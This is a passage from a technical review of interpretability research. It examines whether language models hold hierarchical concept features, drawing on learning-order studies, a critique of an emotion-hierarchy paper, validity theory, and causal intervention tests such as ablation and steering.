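where τ depends on the learning rate and ε is a small number that reflects the starting weights. Suppose there are four things, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Each shares one property with the other member of its pair and has one property of its own. Up to a common scale, s is √3, or about 1.73, for animals versus plants, and 1 for canary versus salmon and for oak versus rose. With ε = 0.001, the network learns the broad distinction at 4.3τ and the fine ones at 6.9τ. With only one layer of weights the formula becomes t = τ ln(s/ε), which gives 7.5τ and 6.9τ, so the order all but disappears.

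The prediction that networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones doesn't depend on an SAE, but confirming it supports only some claims about hierarchy. This network first learns the difference between animals and plants, and it needs no separate "animal" component to do so. The order therefore supports a similarity tree more strongly than it supports a separate parent feature in the network. The opposite order wouldn't refute a hierarchy either. Saxe and colleagues show that if categories at a middle or lower level are especially unlike one another, the distinctions at that level can have the largest singular values and be learned first.

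Two studies found the predicted order in language models. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) used an artificial grammar with categories at three levels. In a training run of 150,000 steps, the word vectors separated the broadest categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by 69,000 and the narrowest by 134,000. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) also reports that broader categories are learned faster and connects this with singular values.

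The evidence from natural text is more contested. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed GPT-2 small through 450 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They compared the words it predicted after 35 verbs such as "give" and 36 verbs of motion such as "go". Differences between the two classes appeared about 50 steps before differences between verbs of the same class. For two other classes of verb, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. A baseline that only counted which words occurred near each verb showed differences within a class first, and Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 has a bias towards abstraction.

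Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, replied with simulated learners that have no classes and whose predictions for each verb depend on that verb alone. A version without random noise still appeared to learn classes before individual verbs in 85% of 5,400 runs, because the two criteria differ. The test for classes requires distances between classes to be consistently larger than distances within them, however small both are, while the test for individual verbs requires the average distance within a class to pass 0.01. Distances of 0.004 between classes and 0.002 within them therefore meet only the first criterion. In a second learner, the order depended on how strongly it smoothed its counts, so the contrast between GPT-2 and the counting baseline doesn't establish a bias towards abstraction.

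A fairer criterion would compare each difference with its own final size. In the noiseless learner, all the differences between verbs grow in proportion, so differences between classes and differences within them reach half their final size together. In the network of Saxe and colleagues, the broad differences reach that point first. Jian and Manning report a similar pattern, in which the divergence between the "give" and "go" classes peaked at step 3,000, but verbs within each class kept diverging until training ended at step 400,000. This is better evidence than a lead of 50 steps, though a statistical test for classes can also reach its ceiling early.

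Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, seem to find the reverse. They trained a separate SAE on each of six checkpoints of a Japanese-English model and classified 100 latents from each SAE by hand. Latents for single tokens, such as "known", became common by the middle of training, and latents for broader concepts, such as the properties of substances, became more common later.

The two results may not conflict. SAEs on random networks also find mostly single-token latents, so the early ones may reflect the input more than learning. The checkpoints were also far apart, at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The separation of verb classes in GPT-2 was clear by step 300, and a comparable stage in this model could fall between two checkpoints. Anyone using learning order as evidence for a tree should therefore save checkpoints densely, especially early on, and apply the same criteria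 to a learner without classes.

### A worked case: the emotion tree

Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, claim that language models organise emotions in a hierarchy that resembles a human one and becomes more complex in larger models. They had GPT-4o write 5,000 sentences, added "The emotion in this sentence is" to each, and recorded the probabilities that Llama models gave to 135 emotion words as the next word. For words a and b, they then multiplied the two probabilities in each sentence and added up the products, which gives C(a, b). Word a becomes a child of b if

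C(a, b) / (sum of C(a, i) over all words i) > threshold

and if this ratio is larger than the one with a and b exchanged. Optimism, for example, becomes a child of joy if the model tends to consider "joy" whenever it considers "optimism", and less so the other way round.

This is an implication tree of answers, not of features. Chance alone should not produce many links, because few words should be common enough in 5,000 varied sentences. But the ratio works like coverage, so the direction of a link in effect depends only on which word is more common overall. A word can therefore end up above a rarer synonym, even though neither is a kind of the other.

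The team compared the trees with an emotion wheel that psychologists published in 1987, which sorts the same 135 words into love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness and fear. The correlation between whether two words shared a cluster in the tree and how far apart their colours were on the wheel was 0.38 for the model with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 for the 70-billion model and 0.51 for the 405-billion model. Although the trees kept growing with model size, their agreement with the human classification was highest at 70 billion parameters.

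These correlations are also less impressive when compared with what a much simpler sorting can achieve. Suppose a system sorts emotion words only into pleasant, unpleasant and surprise. Given the number of words in each of the wheel's six groups, whether two words share a group in this sorting correlates at 0.50 with whether they share one on the wheel. The paper's measure uses colours, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a moderate correlation doesn't require a hierarchy. Okawa and colleagues acknowledge that their tree leaves out pleasantness and arousal, which many theories of emotion treat as basic.

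The team still got coherent groups when they replaced "emotion" with "sentiment" in the prompt, used Reddit comments instead of GPT-4o's sentences, or used models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one prompt or on GPT-4o's style. But all these versions derived a tree from next-word probabilities in the same way, so they test reliability more than validity.

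The team also tried a different method, clustering the models' internal representations of the 135 emotions, and the groups no longer matched the psychological ones. The paper presents this as an advantage of the tree. By Campbell and Fiske's standards, the two methods failed to agree. This failure matters more than the successful repeats because a claim about internal organisation depends on such agreement. The clustering may be the faulty method, but it would be circular to choose the tree because it matches the wheel and then cite the match as evidence.

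Another result looks like the kind of law that Cronbach and Meehl had in mind. The team asked the largest model to answer as 26 different personas and built a tree for each. The model recognised emotions more accurately under personas whose trees had a greater total path length, with a correlation of 0.84. But both measures come from the same model's word probabilities. When answering as a physically disabled person, the model misread 26.5% of all emotions as "frustration". A persona that makes the model repeat one answer will lower the model's accuracy and probably also leave fewer words in the tree, whether or not the tree reflects any understanding.

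The paper reports neither a shuffled baseline nor an intervention. For the baseline, one could shuffle each word's probabilities among the sentences, which would keep common words common but break their links with other words. Comparing the tree with a two-dimensional map of pleasantness and arousal would show whether the tree adds anything. To test for features, one could train probes for joy and optimism on human-labelled texts, then check whether the joy probe responds to optimistic texts more than the optimism probe responds to joyful ones. Until such tests are done, the evidence supports a claim about how Llama models use emotion words, but doesn't establish that the models contain a hierarchy of emotion features.

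### Agreement and causes

Recent proposals would apply validity frameworks to AI more generally. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that more ambitious claims need more evidence, and warns of "measurement phantoms", statistical regularities that researchers mistake for psychological phenomena. In one example, language models reversed many of their moral preferences when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". The emotion tree passed a similar check on its wording. That is enough to support a description of the models' answers, but not a claim about their internal states.

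Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows how a known variable can be mistaken for a construct. When researchers extract factors from language models' benchmark scores, the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for model size. Kearns included size in the statistical model as an influence on abilities, and the dominant factor disappeared. For features, the corresponding variable is how often each latent is active. If a general factor among latents disappears once the analysis accounts for this frequency, it was probably never a parent concept.

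*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that validity depends on causes, not correlations. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This is a deeper objection to all the comparisons above, because on this view even an invalid measurement can produce a perfect multitrait-multimethod matrix. In the earlier "paperwork" example, an SAE latent and a probe trained on human labels could both find the average of the three kinds of document and agree almost perfectly about a parent feature that the network doesn't have.

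In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for "reasoning" to exist inside one. Interpretability might supply the missing causal evidence, but Freiesleben considers its results too fragmentary, since most concern narrow things such as facts about Paris or the addition of numbers. The objection is fair for an ability as broad as reasoning. But a claim about a feature hierarchy concerns specific internal parts, which researchers can change to observe the effects, so it is reasonable to ask for causal evidence as well as agreement between methods.

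## Testing the hierarchy by intervening on the model

Researchers can change a feature while a network is running and measure how the output changes. If "animal" is a real parent of "dog", changing "animal" should have different effects from changing "dog", and researchers can predict most of these effects.

### Removing and adding a direction

In the earlier notation, where a latent has strength f and direction d, there are two ways to remove it from the activation x:

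remove its contribution: x − f d

remove its direction: x − (d · x) d

The results differ if the SAE has absorbed the parent. In the earlier dictionary {animal, animal + dog}, the "animal" latent is inactive on dogs, so removing its contribution changes nothing, even if the network uses "animal" when it processes a dog. Removing the "animal" direction does test whether the network uses it, because only "dog" is left. Switching off the child latent removes both "animal" and "dog", so the two seem inseparable even though the network represents them separately.

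Steering adds a feature, usually by replacing x with x + αmd, where m is a scale such as the latent's maximum activation and α sets the strength.

### What a real hierarchy predicts

A model gives every possible next token a score, its logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The predictions concern the logits of words that go with dogs, with cats and with animals in general:

| Intervention | Dog words | Cat words | General animal words |
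|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "dog" | Fall | No change | No change |
| Remove "animal" | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Add "dog" | Rise most | Rise less or not at all | Rise |
| Add "animal" | Rise | Rise equally | Rise |

The removal test should remove only the part of the "dog" direction that distinguishes dogs from other animals. *Displacement Geometry* reports an average similarity of 0.72 for WordNet pairs. If "dog" and "animal" were that similar, removing the whole "dog" direction would also remove 0.72², or 52%, of the "animal" component, and the test would fail even if the hierarchy were real.

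Adding the whole dog direction should make general animal words more likely, but this is weak evidence because that direction already contains an animal component. Adding only the refinement, the part specific to dogs, is a harder test. If general animal words still become more likely, later layers have probably computed "animal" from "dog".

The last row of the table holds for logits but not for probabilities. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.02 and "cat" 0.01, and adding "animal" raises both logits by 2. The probabilities become about 0.124 and 0.062. The probability of "dog" rises by twice as much, but "dog" is still exactly twice as likely as "cat", so the intervention hasn't favoured either child.

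Interventions can also help when the SAE's data can't distinguish between two dictionaries, such as one with the pure "labrador" refinement c and one with the mixed direction (p + c)/√2, where p is "dog". Suppose a poodle image is represented as 2p + q, where q is the poodle refinement and is orthogonal to both p and c. Removing c leaves this representation unchanged, while removing the mixed direction gives p − c + q, which halves the strength of "dog". If removing the mixed direction harms the network's processing of poodle images and removing c doesn't, c is the better candidate for a child that the network uses separately.

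Removing a proposed parent direction can impair all the children even when the network has no parent feature, so this result is limited evidence for a parent. In the earlier "paperwork" example without a parent, a contract was u + v, a price list v + w and a laboratory report w + u. Removing the documents' average direction turns the contract into (u + v − 2w)/3, which cuts its formal language and money components by two-thirds. The other two documents lose the same share of their components. Researchers should therefore also test the intervention on new children that played no part in defining the parent.

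### Separating higher-order from bifactor structures

Only the bifactor model has a direct path from the general factor to the scores. This suggests testing whether changing the parent still changes the output when the children are held fixed.

In the higher-order model, x = λF + u, so changing g has no effect on the score x if F stays the same. In a bifactor model, x = ag + bs + u, where a and b are the loadings on the general factor g and the specific factor s. Changing g by one unit while s stays the same changes x by a.

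One could raise "animal" in an early layer, then reset "dog", "cat" and the other children in a later layer to their values from an unmodified run. Suppose that raising "animal" by one unit raises "dog" by 0.8 and directly raises the logit of "vet" by 0.5, and that each unit of "dog" raises the same logit by 2. Raising "animal" by one unit then raises the logit by 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 = 2.1 without the reset and by 0.5 with it. In a higher-order structure, where "animal" affects the logit only through its children, the increases would be 1.6 and 0.

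The reset has to cover the whole child, not just its refinement. The Schmid-Leiman transformation shows that if one holds only s fixed in the higher-order model, changing g still changes x by λγ, so the two structures look alike.

A remaining effect doesn't prove a direct path, because "animal" might act through a child the researcher missed, such as "horse", or through a part of the activation the SAE doesn't reconstruct. If the effect keeps shrinking as the researcher resets more children, a higher-order structure becomes more plausible. Overlapping directions cause the opposite error, because resetting a child that contains part of "animal" also undoes part of the change to the parent.

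This test is a derivation from the psychologists' models, not an established procedure. None of the experiments described below held the children fixed.

### Experiments on parents and children

Luo and colleagues train their hierarchical SAE with "feature perturbation", but this does not alter the language model. At a rate of 5%, training replaces a parent's contribution to the SAE's reconstruction with the sum of its children's contributions. A separate loss term penalises any difference between the two. For layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, they measured how often a parent was active when none of its children were, or inactive when at least one was active. This mismatch score was 21.3 with both the perturbation and the loss term, 22.2 without the perturbation and 29.7 without the loss term. The perturbation therefore made little difference to the score, which describes the SAE and does not show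 how Gemma uses the features.

This training would also complicate a later intervention. If a parent's contribution equals the sum of its children's, and "dog" is the only active child of "animal", then removing "dog" subtracts the same vector as removing "animal", so it cannot leave "animal" intact.

The paper's causal benchmarks score each level as a separate SAE and don't test the links. On RAVEL, which measures whether an edit can change one attribute of a thing without changing others, the hierarchical SAE scored 0.521 at its smallest level and 0.654 at its largest, compared with 0.539 and 0.661 for independently trained SAEs. Luo and colleagues suggest steering at several levels of generality as a future use, and Grandien and colleagues present easier steering as a reason to want hierarchies.

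A more direct test comes from Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, who broke activations down into groups of neurons that are active together. The groups for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each also had some of its own. The team gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that", amplified either the core or one day's exclusive neurons, and recorded the change in each day's logit. These are the results for the core and three of the days:

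| Amplified neurons | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Tuesday only | −3.3 | 0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Saturday only | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

The core behaves much as a parent should, raising every day's logit, although not quite equally. Friday's logit rises 1.3 more than Sunday's, which makes Friday about 3.7 times as likely relative to Sunday as before. Each day's exclusive neurons raise that day's logit and, in 40 of 42 cases across the full results, lower those of the other days. This suppression makes sense for mutually exclusive siblings, but it means that adding a refinement also affects its siblings.

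This is good evidence for a shared component, because the team chose the neurons by their activity and then tested their effect on the output. But the table covers only the days of the week, so it doesn't show whether the core would also raise "January". It also doesn't test the intermediate "weekend" level, because neurons shared only by Saturday and Sunday are in neither the core nor the exclusive groups. It doesn't distinguish between the two structures either, because the core might act by activating features for individual days in later layers. In a broader comparison, Shafran and colleagues report that parent features often cover the causal effects of their children.

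Removing something specific can also leave something general intact. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes removing a component for the first letter of a word. When asked for the first letter of "break", the model still tended to answer with a letter, ranking single letters highly, but many of them were wrong, such as K, E and A.

Other evidence suggests that siblings may be harder to separate than a child and its parent. *ExpertLens* (2025) compares the sets of units useful for steering towards different concepts. "Vehicle" shared units with its child concepts, but "motorcycle" and "bicycle" were more strongly associated with each other than with "vehicle". Removing all the units for "motorcycle" might therefore damage "bicycle" more than "vehicle", so an intervention should target only what is specific to the child.

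In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) tested whether models use the relation between parent and child. For example, they told four models that dogs have a made-up property and asked whether corgis have it too. To look for a part of the activation that represents whether one thing is a kind of the other, they learned a rotation of the activations, copied part of the rotated activation from one prompt into another, and checked whether the answer changed as a taxonomy would predict.

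It did so 80–85% of the time on a balanced set of pairs. The team then used pairs for which taxonomy and similarity disagree. For example, by their human-based measure, a bee is more similar to "bird" than a penguin is. On these pairs, accuracy fell to 63–67%, where guessing would give 50%. When the team instead measured similarity using word meanings in text, accuracy fell only from 86–90% to 81–85%. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models entangle taxonomy with similarity. Some of the fall may have occurred because the models' unaltered answers also followed similarity, while the team scored accuracy against a perfect taxonomy. Either way, the result doesn't support a pure implication tree.

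### Controls, strengths and side effects

Any large change to an activation can disrupt a model, so the control has to make an equally large change. An activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so removing a random direction takes away on average only 1/2,304 of its squared length. If "animal" accounts for 5% of the squared length, removing it takes away about 115 times as much, and removing random directions will seem harmless. A fairer control subtracts a random vector of the same length as the "animal" component.

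Real latents can serve as a further control, because random vectors may push the activation into states the model never encounters. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) compares removing latents that seem to detect grammatical errors with removing an equal number of random latents. Removing the first group should affect ungrammatical sentences but not grammatical ones. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) also uses random features as a control, matching the number in each layer and drawing them from outside the concept groups. For a hierarchy, suitable controls are latents from another branch with similar activation strengths. Removing the "dog" latent should affect "cat" less than "dog", and removing the "violin" latent should affect neither.

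Parents and children may need different steering strengths to have the same effect. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that how close a latent's direction is to those of other latents partly predicts the strength it needs, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in size. Siblings in a similarity tree are close together, so using the same strength α for every latent could systematically disadvantage parents or children. Shafran and colleagues instead set the strength in their steering tests by how much it changed the model's output probabilities, and tried seven sizes of change in both directions. The same procedure would allow a fair comparison between levels.

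Intervening on a single latent may also understate a concept's effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining similar latents improves steering, so when a parent feature has split into several latents, researchers should test them together as well as separately.

A parent with a convincing label may still steer badly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared 90 SAEs and found a rank correlation of about 0.30 between interpretability and steering. If there are no ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs steers better about 65% of the time. They chose the best of six steering strengths on half of the prompts and tested it on the rest. A language model rated the outputs from 0 to 2 on concept expression, instruction following and fluency, and the final score was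 the harmonic mean of the three. A parent can therefore get a low score because it damages fluency, even if it affects all its children as predicted, so it is better to report the three scores separately. Tests on unrelated tasks are also needed, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) provides an evaluation suite for steering methods.

### When several causal explanations pass

Removing a feature can have no effect even if the model uses it, because another pathway may compensate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient for the same behaviour. Hierarchies are especially prone to it. If "dog" implies "animal", later layers may reconstruct "animal" from "dog" after a researcher removes it. Repeating the removal in every later layer, or removing "mammal" at the same time, would help to reveal the other pathway.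 The weakness of adding a feature is that it can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

Even perfect results may not identify a unique explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 parts of the network, each of which could do the task alone, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per part. They also tested two candidate algorithms by changing the network's internal states and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons.

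The problem grew with the size of the network. When each hidden layer had five neurons instead of two, the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. These networks are far simpler than a language model, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales has to show why. These results imply that even if one feature tree passes every intervention test, a different tree might pass too.

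The risk is greater when researchers learn a flexible mapping between the network and their explanation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can align any network with any algorithm for its task. The paper also tests this on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. With a powerful nonlinear mapping, Pythia models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of interventions. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists, not that researchers can learn it from limited data, but these experiments show that the problem also arises in practice.

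The natural response is to restrict the mapping. Sutter and colleagues note that their result doesn't apply to linear mappings, and in the 410-million-parameter Pythia, a linear mapping came close to perfect alignment only after full training. An SAE direction is even more restricted, provided researchers fix it before seeing the effects of the interventions. Rodriguez and colleagues used a linear mapping and also tried replacing "Yes" and "No" with the irrelevant words "chart" and "view". Accuracy was always lower with these labels, so the mapping wasn't simply memorising arbitrary answers. But any restriction assumes something about how the network stores concepts, and a single direction would be a poor choice for the years, which lie on a curve.

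More targeted tests can rule out more explanations. Méloux and colleagues found fewer possible explanations when they trained a network on more tasks at once, up to about four. A hierarchy can be tested in a similar way, because changing a single "animal" direction should have the right effects on dogs, cats, horses and new animals, and no effect on violins. Holding the children fixed adds another test, for which the higher-order and bifactor accounts predict different results. These tests can rule out many rival trees, but more than one may remain. The 159 matches in the tiny network all survived even though the search considered only groups of whole neurons.
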